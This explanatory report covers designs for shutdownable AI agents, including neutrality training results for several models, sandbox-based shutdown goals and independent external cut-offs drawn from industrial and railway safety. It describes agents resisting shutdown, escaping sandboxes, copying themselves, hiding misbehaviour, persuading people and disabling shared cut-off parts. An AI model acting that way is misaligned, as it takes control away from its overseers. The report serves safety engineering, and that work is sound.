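Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target. In the targets below, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

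- Q-learning uses r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions available next.
- Sarsa uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next.

Suppose the payment agent can send one large batch worth 10 points, which passes through a checkpoint, or several small batches worth 8 points in total, which do not. During training the director halts half of the large batches at the checkpoint, and a halted batch earns nothing. Ignoring the discount factor γ, Sarsa averages over what actually happened and values the large batch at 5, so the agent learns to avoid the checkpoint by sending small batches. Q-learning values the large batch by the best action available at the checkpoint, which is submitting the batch for 10 points, so the agent keeps sending large batches however often the director halts them.

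Sarsa can give the same result if its target is changed to use the action the agent would have chosen had nobody intervened, instead of the action that actually came next. With either method, the agent eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, provided it gets enough uninterrupted runs to learn what submitting a batch is worth.

The result depends on how the interruption reaches the agent. An interruption that replaces the agent's action with another one does not change Q-learning's estimates. But if submitting a batch sometimes ends the run with no reward, Q-learning lowers its estimate of the value of submitting, just as Sarsa does. The method that *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* used to train language models learns from the answers the model actually gave, so the guarantee for Q-learning does not cover it. A capable agent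 could also learn about an interruption before experiencing one, for example by reading an email that says the director plans to stop it tomorrow.

Safe interruptibility also assumes that somebody can already override the agent. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes Orseau and Armstrong's work as a way to make agents that do not resist people's changes to their actions. Their method can keep an agent from learning to avoid the override, but it does not provide a working override.

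### Neutrality about the time of shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent with no preference about how long it runs. A trajectory is a possible "life" of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, so that it does its work well, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". By his definition, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

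Having no preference between two lengths differs from giving them equal scores. Thornley gives the example of a person who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either one. Scores can't represent these preferences, because both kinds of mint would have to score the same as pistachio, yet mint with chips would have to score higher than plain mint. Such preferences are incomplete, so Thornley's earlier theorem about the rarity of ties, which assumed complete preferences, doesn't apply. Clark also accepts that his argument for an incentive to resist doesn't cover an agent with such preferences.

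A capable agent seldom chooses its length outright, because whatever it does, it has some chance of being shut down early and some chance of being shut down late. Thornley therefore adds the principle that an agent with no preference between outcomes should not give anything up to make one more likely than another. For example, someone who doesn't care which flavour a spinning wheel selects will not bribe the server to bias the wheel. Thornley proves that if a POST agent has no preferences between lengths and follows this principle, it will not give anything up to make one length more likely than another, a property he calls Neutrality.

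His main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, there is a 90 per cent chance that it stops after making one paperclip and a 10 per cent chance that it continues and makes three. Resisting shutdown uses the effort needed to make one paperclip and reverses these probabilities.

| Choice | Total if stopped early | Total if stopped late | Chance of stopping late | Average |
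|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its choices separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at both lengths, so the neutral agent allows it. Thornley's agent accepts shutdown even though its goal, making paperclips, is worthless. The design can therefore serve as a safeguard when developers have failed to give an agent good goals.

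The proof requires that resisting shutdown use up resources the agent could have put toward its goal. Thornley thinks this is true in almost all situations and discusses the exceptions. For example, the paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, and so block the button by accident. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all.

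A harder exception is an agent that would take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects to make ten paperclips if it resists and survives, but three if it is allowed to continue. Resisting is better if the agent stops late and worse if it stops early, so Neutrality does not determine which it chooses. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail. In his example, this raises its chance of surviving only from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

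An agent might also create other agents. A reply published with *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* acknowledges that POST alone does not guarantee that it won't. But exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

A more ordinary problem is that Neutrality does not require an agent to obey a stop order sent as text if the agent can ignore it without giving anything up. Thornley's argument implies that the agent won't give anything up to avoid shutdown, but it relies on a mechanism that stops the agent when people use it.

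### Training agents to be neutral

To train a neutral agent, developers have to reward it for varying its length without letting it plan the variation. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward called DReST for this purpose. The agent goes through the same task many times, and its reward on run number i is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

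Here c is the agent's score on the task, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.5, a perfect first run earns 1. On the second run, a perfect score earns about 0.71 if the agent repeats its earlier length and about 1.41 if it switches. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and do as well as it can within that length.

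*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. The networks moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The experimenters scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same run length, to 1, for one that chooses between two run lengths with equal probability. In the October results, networks trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 and those trained with DReST scored about 0.75 to 0.77. The DReST networks also collected a larger share of the coins available in the run length they had chosen, by 11 per cent with one training method and 17 per cent with another.

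In April, Cullen and colleagues reported near-perfect neutrality for a language model. They later found that the order of the options caused part of the effect, so they reran the experiments with larger models and shuffled options. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports the new results for four models, each trained on 2,048 questions that asked it to choose when it would be shut down and how good its work would be. After DReST training, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on neutrality, compared with 0.06 or less after ordinary training, and they almost always chose the better work for the shutdown time they had picked.

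A separate test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence their shutdown, which the training questions had not covered. In one example, a model summarising a legal case has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3 for its work, and a 35 per cent chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse it because the work is worse whether shutdown comes early or late. A follow-up test used questions in which the average gain was smaller. The table gives the share of answers in which each model accepted lower scores to influence its shutdown.

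| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST moved every model in the intended direction, and added randomness alone does not explain the change. Randomness would push the rates towards 50 per cent, but two models fell below that on the small-gain test. The models also still influenced their shutdown in at least 95 per cent of answers when doing so improved their work, and in at most 8 per cent when it lowered both the scores and the average.

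But a fully neutral agent would score 0 per cent in every column. On the main test, all four models still gave something up to influence their shutdown in about two-thirds or more of their answers. The models were also small and were answering multiple-choice questions, and nobody yet knows whether the training would affect a capable agent using real tools. The experiments support the claim that training can shift this preference, but the trained models are still far from agents that an operator could rely on to accept shutdown.

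### Shutdown as the goal

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the agent's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. An agent too weak to shut itself down does the work, while a dangerously capable one shuts itself down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes a 2016 forerunner by Jarryd Martin and colleagues as "suicidal" because it seeks to shut down immediately if it can. People can get work out of such an agent only if something blocks its access to the shutdown button. Conitzer reports that Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest making the button reachable by an agent with dangerous capabilities, and also offering access to it in exchange for completed tasks.

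Conitzer's version puts one sandbox, a restricted computing environment, inside another. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as people can make it, and a simple shutdown button lies between them. Any ability that would worry people should also let the agent escape the inner sandbox. If they worry that it might gain unrestricted web access, they can set up a public page that shuts the agent down as soon as anyone visits it, and give the agent the address. If they worry that it might manipulate people, they can provide puzzles about what others are thinking that are easier than real manipulation.

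He sketches a proof that nobody would then build a dangerous agent. It makes four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, a lesser set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People will test an agent with abilities between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
3. That agent will escape and press the button immediately.
4. People will then stop building stronger agents.

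The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, and Conitzer presents the proof mainly to show how strong they are. They require designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, and they rule out sudden jumps in ability. The third assumption takes the agent's cooperation for granted, since an agent could be able to escape without having learned the goal that would make it escape.

Even an agent that has learned the goal may pursue it harmfully. Thornley's first theorem implies that an agent that prefers to shut down will try to get someone to press the button. A payment agent that cannot reach the button itself might pay a supplier twice in full view of the director so that the director shuts it down. An agent that can leave the inner sandbox doesn't need to do this, because it can use Conitzer's nearby button, but many agents that can't solve the puzzles could still make a costly payment.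 Offering shutdown as a reward for good work does not fully solve this, because the director can withhold the reward from a misbehaving agent only by leaving it running.

Conitzer notes that the agent might also shut itself down by destroying far more than itself, create other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or delay while it arranges the world to suit its plan. An agent whose only goal is to press the button may find a way to do so without shutting down, and one whose only goal is to be shut down may find a worse way than the button. He suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the button. Even then, a model that has learned in training to complete every objective it receives may put off the shutdown until it has finished the secondary task.

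The design can also cause a sudden loss of service if the agent works well for years and people come to depend on it before it escapes. Returning to an older model may help, but if the agent escaped because of a newly published discovery, the older model may be able to use it too. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an agent will either solve at once or never solve. He also worries that developers will respond to each shutdown by making the next escape harder, which would defeat the purpose of the failsafe.

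### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues that some designs of this kind carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they give up performance for safety. His example is a POST agent in a grid where each run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins. The POST agent is neutral between the shorter and longer runs, so it presses the button only some of the time and collects fewer coins on average. The loss can grow without limit as designers add coins that only the longer run can reach, because the POST agent still chooses at random.

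The higher scores that Cullen and colleagues report do not resolve this. Their measure of usefulness compares an agent's result with the best possible one for the length it chose, so an agent that stops early and collects the one coin in reach gets the maximum score. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense and leave a direct test to future work.

Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that he will have more money if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not the state jails him. This reasoning ignores that not paying affects his chance of being jailed. Thornley considers a similar comparison and replies that the person in it prefers one outcome to the other, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long one. This reply defends the agent's consistency but doesn't help a user who wanted the extra coins.

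Thornley's better answer is that deployed agents can rarely choose outright how long they run, and that neutral agents can still plan ahead. In his example, an agent can put $1 into the user's account now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. If the agent gives equal weight to stopping early and to running on, the first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Investing is clearly right when the chance of an early shutdown is 1 per cent, as Thornley supposes. But the agent ignores how likely each outcome is, so it would also invest if that chance were 99 per cent, when the user would get 3 cents on average instead of a dollar. Designers can set different weights during training, but the agent will not adjust them as the odds change.

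How much this matters depends on who should decide when the agent stops. Suppose the payment agent is due to stop at five o'clock and needs another hour to finish. A neutral agent will not put effort into securing that hour, so someone else has to notice the unfinished work and extend the run. This is a real drawback, but the designers set out to build an agent that does not extend its own run. The drawback may be small in a hospital or a bank, where staff set the hours anyway, but it could be much larger for an agent that has to work alone for weeks.

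Thorstad offers POST as an illustration, but his argument does not apply to all five designs. An agent that defers in the off-switch game scores 6 instead of 2 in the worked example, although somebody has to spend time checking its proposals. Q-learning has no comparable drawback, because it keeps the agent on the task that is best without interruptions. An indifferent agent works normally until somebody presses the button, then does worse because it did not prepare for that. A shutdown-seeking agent may waste effort trying to escape, though Conitzer expects that designers could make it worthwhile for the agent to give up soon.

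### Relying on training or on an outside mechanism

All five designs depend on training having produced the intended preferences or habits, so Thornley's doubts about training an agent to do what people want, or never to interfere with its shutdown button, also apply to them. He adds that developers may reward the wrong behaviour and that a capable agent might begin to work against its training partway through. He expects POST to suffer less from these problems because it is a simpler condition and developers can easily observe how long an agent ran. Given the rates in the table, this expectation still needs testing. Developers can use tests like those of Biyani and colleagues to find agents that disobey before deployment, but they cannot tell from a good result which preferences produced it.

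A mechanism outside the system, such as the bank's block on the payment agent's login, avoids this uncertainty. An operator can test it directly by blocking the login and trying to make a payment. This is a strong reason to prioritize the outside mechanism for current systems running on servers that the operator controls.

A cut-off tested against today's agents may not hold against more capable ones. Conitzer notes that even the strongest sandbox needs some channel through which people can use the agent, and that the agent might send text messages through it to persuade someone to change its computing environment. Closing the channel would make the agent useless. Thornley adds that an agent could hide its misbehaviour, copy itself to other servers or, further in the future, control people's access to its energy source. Clark points out that an agent need not attack the mechanism if it can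 make people less likely to use it. People would keep the authority to stop the agent but never exercise it. These arguments concern far more capable systems, and they don't establish how capable a system would have to be.

The two approaches can strengthen each other. A neutral agent gives way only when resisting would put it at a disadvantage, and people can increase that disadvantage from outside. Thornley suggests, for example, that they could pledge to stop supporting or trading with agents that resist. Neutrality also makes an outside cut-off easier to protect, because the agent will not give up any of its work to disable the cut-off or talk the director out of using it.

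Other combinations need more care. An indifferent agent may dismantle a cut-off if the parts are useful to it, so the cut-off has to be out of its reach. A shutdown-seeking agent may misbehave to trigger a cut-off that responds to misbehaviour, so the harm it can do before the cut-off acts has to be small. Because any of these designs may fail in training without anyone noticing, engineers should build the cut-off to stop an agent that resists.

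## Cut-offs that work from outside the system

To stop an agent that resists, a cut-off has to act on something the agent needs in order to run or to have effects, such as electricity or access to a bank account. The agent must not control anything between the operator and that thing. M-5 needed the ship's power, but it could keep people away from the connection. The finance director's call to the bank is a better cut-off, because the payment agent can't pay anyone without its login and plays no part in the call. If the company later had the same agent run its telephones, the agent would control the director's line to the bank, even though nothing at the bank had changed. An engineer therefore has to check the whole path, from whatever alerts the director to the computer that refuses the login.

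Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that an outside cut-off usually exists because the program that carries out a model's requests is conventional software. An operator can stop that program by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. This works only while those controls stay out of the agent's reach, so accounts that an agent administers itself provide no outside cut-off.

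### Five places to cut

Cutting the electricity stops every computation on the circuit. A breaker opens in a fraction of a second, but data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the mains supply fails, so the operator has to cut the supply between the batteries and the machines. Copies of the model elsewhere keep running, and other systems can still carry out instructions the agent has already given them. The cut also stops everything else on the circuit and erases the machines' working memory, which investigators might have wanted. At Grangemouth in Scotland in May 2000, several substations lost all power. According to Brightmine's *Lessons from Grangemouth*, this forced an emergency shutdown of the oil refinery and the chemical plants and affected the plants that supplied the site's utilities. That was an accident, but a deliberate cut to a widely shared supply could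 do similar damage.

An operator can instead disable the processors that run the model or restrict the links between them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list both among the controls a data centre could apply, and see no technological hurdle to controls at that level. Either measure takes effect once the command reaches the machines, and can leave the cooling system and other customers' computers running. But the operator has to know which machines are running the model. Barnett and colleagues, like Vermeer, expect shutdown to be far harder once copies have spread beyond data centres. They also caution that people may find software controls easier to subvert than other kinds, which is one reason for proposals to build a permission requirement into the chips themselves.

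Disconnecting the network, for example by pulling a cable, immediately stops the agent from communicating with anything on the other side of the break, but the agent keeps running. It can still change files and machines on its own side, and jobs it has already scheduled with outside services will still run. Staff who monitor the agent over the same network can no longer see what it is doing, so monitoring should have its own connection. Anything else on that part of the network also goes offline.

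Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the agent's program use an account or a service. Revoking them usually does the least damage of the five cuts, because the clerk can keep paying suppliers with her own login, as long as she and the agent don't share one. The agent keeps running and can still use any account whose credentials haven't been revoked. How quickly revocation works depends on the service that checks the credentials. If it stores recent approvals, as OpenAI's Control Room does, the agent keeps its access until those approvals expire.

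Where an AI system runs physical equipment, the last component before the physical effect is an actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch). A cut-off at the actuator stops the effect even if the AI keeps sending commands. HSE, the British safety regulator, says that a trip signal, which orders a protective stop, can normally act directly on the final contactor. It advises caution about sending the signal through programmable motor controls, because they can fail in ways that are hard to predict. A contactor opens almost instantly, but a large valve may take much longer to close. HSE also warns that actuators are often the most unreliable part of a protective system. The damage from a stop depends on what the equipment was doing, and can range from none for a conveyor belt to an explosion for a cooling pump.

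An operator who has several of these cut-offs can start with the narrowest. The finance director would first have the bank revoke the agent's login. If the agent also had access to other accounts, she would have someone disconnect its server, and cut the power only if that failed. Afterwards, someone has to close each scheduled task and outstanding instruction in turn, which Perez compares to the orderly shutdown of a chemical plant.

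### Separating protection from control

A refinery has a control system that keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. HSE's *Functional safety* notes that designers normally build such systems to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents, and that accidents often follow when these systems fail. A plant therefore also has a protection system, which brings the process to a safe state only when a measurement crosses a limit. In the strictest designs, the protection system has its own sensors, logic and valves. An AI that runs a process does the work of the control system, so its cut-off should be as separate from the AI as the protection system is from the control system.

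IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets out this separation for process plants. The first edition (IEC, 2003) required a control system to be independent enough that it could not compromise the protection system, unless the plant built the control system to the same safety standard. It allowed the two systems to share some parts after a risk analysis. Sharing a part can let one fault cause an emergency and disable the response to it. For example, if a shared pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, the control system keeps pumping while the real pressure rises, and the protection system doesn't react because it gets the same reading. Edition 2.1 keeps clauses on relying on the control system for protection and on common-cause failures.

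Systems can also share things that don't appear on a diagram of their parts. HSE tells inspectors to consider power supplies, rooms, cable routes, maintenance procedures and staff, and says that independent systems should not share a multicore cable. For an AI agent, the equivalents include a cloud account or administrator password that it shares with its monitor, and an update that reaches both on the same night.

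Older industrial protection systems typically had no connection to the control system, but integrated ones are increasingly common, according to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety. Instead of complete separation, designers of integrated systems rely on separate processors, different hardware and software, and fault-tolerant communication. These measures suit components that may break, but they are less reassuring for an AI system that can write software and explore the network it runs on, so complete separation is the better model for AI shutdown.

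#### Stopping in the right order

Switching off a plant all at once may be dangerous. If a reactor running a heat-producing reaction exceeds its temperature limit, the protection system might close the feed valves, keep the cooling water and stirrer running, and inject a substance that slows the reaction. Operators would turn off the pumps only after the contents had cooled. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Cutting the site's electricity would also stop the feed, but it would stop the cooling and stirring too. HSE warns that losing a single utility can make such a reaction run away. It therefore treats the supplies that protective actions depend on as part of the protection system, with the same need for reliability.

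If an AI system runs the reactor, the protection system must be able to carry out the whole shutdown sequence without it. Relying on the AI to shut the plant down gradually would make the shutdown depend on its cooperation again, even if it can predict the process better than any person.

In the machinery standards Perez describes, a category 0 stop removes power immediately, while a category 1 stop slows the machine under control before removing power. The second is a compromise that an operator can apply to an agent by adding a deadline. The finance director asks the payment agent to finish its current batch and list what remains, and a timer at the bank revokes its login after two minutes whether or not it has finished. The delay lets a cooperative agent leave its work in order, but it also gives an uncooperative one two more minutes to act. This is acceptable only if the agent can't do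 much harm in that time, for instance because the bank also caps its payments.

#### Emergency stops and sensors

An automatic system may miss an emergency that a person can see. The IEC therefore called for a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that acts on the final valves or switches without going through the computer that decides when to trip, so it still works if that computer has crashed. Once the process is in a safe state, it has to stay there until someone resets it, unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise. For the payment agent, this means the bank restores the login only after a named person asks for it, however often the agent retries.

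The button should also be within reach of whoever is likely to be there. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The child could use a switch on the wall but not a shutdown command in an app.

Sensors need to be as independent as switches, and they should measure what matters as directly as possible. HSE recommends measuring the force on a reactor's stirrer rather than the speed of its shaft, because the shaft still turns after the blades have fallen off. People can also misread accurate alarms. Perez recounts that in 2014, control-room staff at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed alarms to a familiar problem with condensed liquid, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers. An automatic trip does not depend on anyone interpreting an alarm correctly, although someone still has to choose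 its limit well.

### Going safe when the connection fails

A stop signal is useless if the wire that carries it has broken. Railway engineers solved this problem in the nineteenth century by making the brake act when the connection failed. The UK's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* let the government order companies to fit passenger trains with continuous brakes, which had to work on every vehicle in the train. The brake had to apply itself if the connection along the train was interrupted, and the driver and the guards each had to be able to apply it. It also had to be in regular daily use, so crews would soon discover a defect.

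In the compressed-air version, a pipe runs the length of the train and the pressure in it holds the brakes off. Each vehicle carries its own tank of air. When the driver lets air out of the pipe, the falling pressure causes a valve on each vehicle to send air from the tank to the brakes. The same thing happens if a coupling breaks and tears the pipe, so loose carriages stop without any message from the locomotive.

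Process plants apply the same principle with valves that an electric current holds open and a spring closes when the current fails. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice but that IEC 61511 does not require it. For equipment that does not go to a safe state when it loses power, IEC required a backup supply and a way to detect the loss.

#### Lac-Mégantic

A design that is fail-safe against one failure can be dangerous under another. In *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, Peacock (1968) remarked that railway brakes traditionally had a large element of "fail-safe" but that nobody had precisely defined the term. An accident in Quebec in July 2013 showed that the definition can matter a great deal.

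An engineer parked a crude oil train for the night on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set some hand brakes and left one locomotive running, which kept the air brakes supplied. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down and switched off its electrical breakers. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* found that they had followed railway instructions. But with no locomotive running, air leaked from the brakes, and the pressure fell by about 1 pound per square inch each minute. Shortly before 1 a.m., when the pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders was down to 27 pounds per square inch, the train began to roll. It derailed in the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

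The air brake could stop a moving train when its pipe broke, because each vehicle's tank held enough air for that, but it could not hold a parked train indefinitely. Switching off the locomotive removed the energy keeping the train in its safe state. Shutting down an AI system could similarly disable safeguards if its computers also run the cooling, the door locks or the alarms. A safe state that has to last should need no energy supply, like a hand brake or a valve that a spring holds shut.

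#### Watchdogs

A watchdog timer makes software fail safe in a similar way. It is a separate circuit that counts down and, at zero, cuts the power or triggers a protective stop. A working program restarts the countdown at regular intervals. If the countdown lasts five seconds, a program that freezes loses power within five seconds, even if no one notices the fault.

An ordinary watchdog timer protects only against a program that freezes, because an AI agent that is doing the wrong thing can still restart the countdown on time. To guard against misbehaviour, a person or an independent monitor has to check what the agent is doing before restarting the countdown. The timer then becomes a dead man's switch, which stops a system unless someone regularly renews its permission to continue. A short countdown limits the harm an agent can do after the person or monitor stops restarting it, but it also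 causes more needless stops, because even a brief fault in the monitor or its connection halts the agent.

Railways had a human version of this rule. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book from London's Metropolitan Railway on detonators, small charges that staff laid on the rails to warn an approaching driver. If no further signal followed the explosion, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

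#### Rockets

A rocket in flight is an extreme example of equipment that has no harmless way to respond when it loses its signal. If an American rocket goes off course, safety staff destroy it by transmitting a signal to a termination system on board, as Ground Based Space Matters' *The FAA Requires both Positive Safety Controls and Risk Caps* (2017) describes. Under the definition used by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, a flight safety system may also end a flight without breaking up the vehicle, for example by stopping engine thrust. This cut-off depends on a command, so both the transmitter on the ground and the equipment on the rocket have to work.

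American launch rules made up for this by requiring the termination system to operate independently of the rocket's other systems, and a second transmitter to take over automatically if the main one failed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR § 417.307* (2012) let staff use the rocket's own guidance data when deciding whether to end a flight, but only if an independent tracking source had validated the data first. *14 CFR § 417.309* (2011) also required an analysis to rule out hidden electrical paths that might block the termination system or set it off by accident.

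Some hospital pumps keep patients alive, and as with the rocket, stopping the flow whenever a signal fails might be as dangerous as letting it continue. The cut-off for such equipment needs its own power and a second route for the command, and it should switch the pump to a simple preset dose rather than turn it off.

### Testing a cut-off

A cut-off that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a relay develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average. If staff test it once a year, a fault will go unnoticed for six months on average, so the relay will be broken for about 1/20 × 1/2 = 1/40 of the time and will fail in about one emergency in 40. With monthly tests, it would fail in about one in 480. To keep failures to one in 100, staff would have to test the relay about every five months.

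HSE's rule of thumb for protection systems that plants seldom need is that the time between tests should be about a tenth of the average time between failures, and about a tenth of the average time between emergencies. It recommends end-to-end tests under the conditions staff would expect in a real stop. For the payment agent, the test should start with the director's call to the bank and end with a refused payment. Checking only whether the bank answers the phone would not reveal that the block no longer works.

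Staff also have to test each cut-off alone. Before the Lac-Mégantic derailment, railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves. But the engineer left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, as Progressive Railroading's *TSB finds 18 factors caused Lac-Megantic derailment, calls for additional safety measures* (2014) reports. Because both kinds of brake were holding the train, the test did not reveal that the hand brakes were too weak to hold it alone.

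### How much a second cut-off adds

Suppose two cut-offs each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If their failures are unrelated, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 times, so adding the second cut-off makes a failed shutdown 100 times less likely.

The calculation changes if some failures have a common cause, meaning one event that disables both cut-offs because they share a part. Let p be the chance that a cut-off fails, and β the fraction of its failures that have a common cause. The chance that both fail is then approximately

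β × p + ((1 − β) × p)².

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about once in 900 demands. This is about eleven times the rate given by simple multiplication, even though only a tenth of the failures have a common cause.

| Arrangement | Share of failures with a common cause | All fail about once in |
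|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | – | 100 demands |
| Two cut-offs | 0% | 10,000 demands |
| Two cut-offs | 5% | 1,700 demands |
| Two cut-offs | 10% | 900 demands |
| Three cut-offs | 10% | 1,000 demands |

Adding a third cut-off with the same shared weakness only improves the result from one failure in about 900 demands to one in 1,000, because the shared failures alone disable all three once in 1,000 demands. Halving the common failures of the original pair reduces failures much more. An engineer with money for one improvement will therefore usually gain more by looking for the shared part than by buying another switch.

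Separate safety devices may fail together because they share something as simple as the weather. On a steep grade in British Columbia, the emergency brakes stopped a Canadian Pacific grain train, but it later began to move on its own, according to Trains' *Safety board issues findings and recommendations after probe of fatal CP runaway*. Each car had its own brake cylinder, but investigators found that cylinders across the train were leaking air and that extreme cold had made the leaks worse, according to FreightWaves' *CP refutes faulty brakes as cause of fatal train derailment*. The railway disputed that its brakes caused the accident. The investigators recommended automatic parking brakes, which would add protection that does not depend on the air in the cylinders.

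People are often the largest common cause of failure. HSE puts the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action when needed at one in ten typically and one in 100 at best. If the same director has to order both the bank's block and the disconnection of the server, the two cuts will fail together about one in every ten times they are needed, and better switches would barely change this. Giving a second person the authority to act would help, as would having an independent monitor trigger one of the cuts automatically.

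The AI's obedience could count as another layer of protection, since the operator will usually ask it to stop first. The IEC lets plants count an ordinary control system this way, but only for less than a tenfold reduction in risk. One reason for caution is that part of the control system may have started the emergency, and this applies at least as strongly to an AI agent. Several models in the tests by Biyani and colleagues obeyed verified orders far more often than nine times in ten, but those tests did not measure interference with a cut-off.

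### When failures are not random

These formulas describe faults that occur regardless of anyone's intentions. An emergency does not make a corroded relay more likely to fail, for example. But if an AI system can act on something its cut-offs share, their failures may be related in a way that nobody could detect from records of broken relays.

If there is a chance q that the system has disabled the shared part by the time people need the cut-offs, the chance that both cut-offs in the example fail becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.001081. With q at 5 per cent, both fail about once in 20 demands instead of once in 900. Nobody knows q for a real agent. It depends on the agent's abilities and goals, and it may change with the next version of the model. Hundreds of successful tests with a cooperative agent would be little help in estimating it.

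Multiplying the cut-offs' failure rate by the AI's refusal rate creates a similar problem, because the two failures may not be independent. If the agent refuses one request in ten and the pair of cut-offs fails once in 900 demands, multiplication gives a combined failure rate of about one in 9,000. But the operator needs the cut-offs only after the agent has failed to stop. If it failed to stop because it is working against its operators, that is also when it is most likely to have interfered with the cut-offs.

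Process plants have already faced deliberate interference, though from people rather than AI. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the protection system's controllers. Perez reports that they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The protection system went to a safe state when the attack went wrong, but no calculation based on component faults could have predicted the attack. HSE's *cyber security* now treats threats from networks, maintenance work, software upgrades and unauthorised access as part of plant safety.

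Using different technology for each cut-off, which engineers call diversity, protects against a design fault in one product. It doesn't help if the same administrator account controls both products. Since nobody can estimate q with confidence, removing the shared part is safer than allowing for it in a calculation. The table applies that rule to the five cut-offs and lists outside evidence that each has worked.

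| Cut-off | Parts it must not share with the AI | Outside evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | The breaker and its controls; software that manages the building; door locks on the route to the breaker; any battery or generator that supplies the AI's machines from beyond the breaker | A meter on the supply cable reads zero |
| Computing hardware | The network and accounts that administrators use to manage the machines; the record of which machines run the model | The machines' power use falls to the level of idle equipment |
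| Network connection | The settings of the equipment that carries the traffic; the connection that staff use for monitoring; the telephones or messages they use to order the cut | The network provider sees no traffic from the AI's machines |
| Credentials | The accounts that can issue or restore credentials; the email address or phone number for recovering a password; any login that staff also use | The outside service refuses a test login and shows no new activity |
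| Physical actuators | The sensors that trigger the stop; the logic that decides on it; the final valve or contactor; the wiring between them; the power needed to reach and hold the safe state | A separate instrument measures the flow, force or movement directly |

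## Chips that stop unless permission is renewed

An operator can cut an AI system's power, network or accounts only after finding the machines it runs on, which is no help if someone has stolen the chips or is running a copy of the model in an unknown data centre. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, shielded and disconnected from the internet. He proposes building a dead man's switch into the chip, so that it stops working unless its permission is renewed.

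Anyone who wants to keep a chip running can block a command to stop it, for instance by unplugging a cable. If the chip stops unless permission is renewed, unplugging the cable only brings the stop closer. An opponent would have to forge a permission, which is far harder than blocking a message. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a design of the more usual kind, in which an outside authority could send a signed trigger that slows the chip. The paper acknowledges that an AI model or a hostile person may try to intercept or block the trigger.

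### Petrie's security blocks

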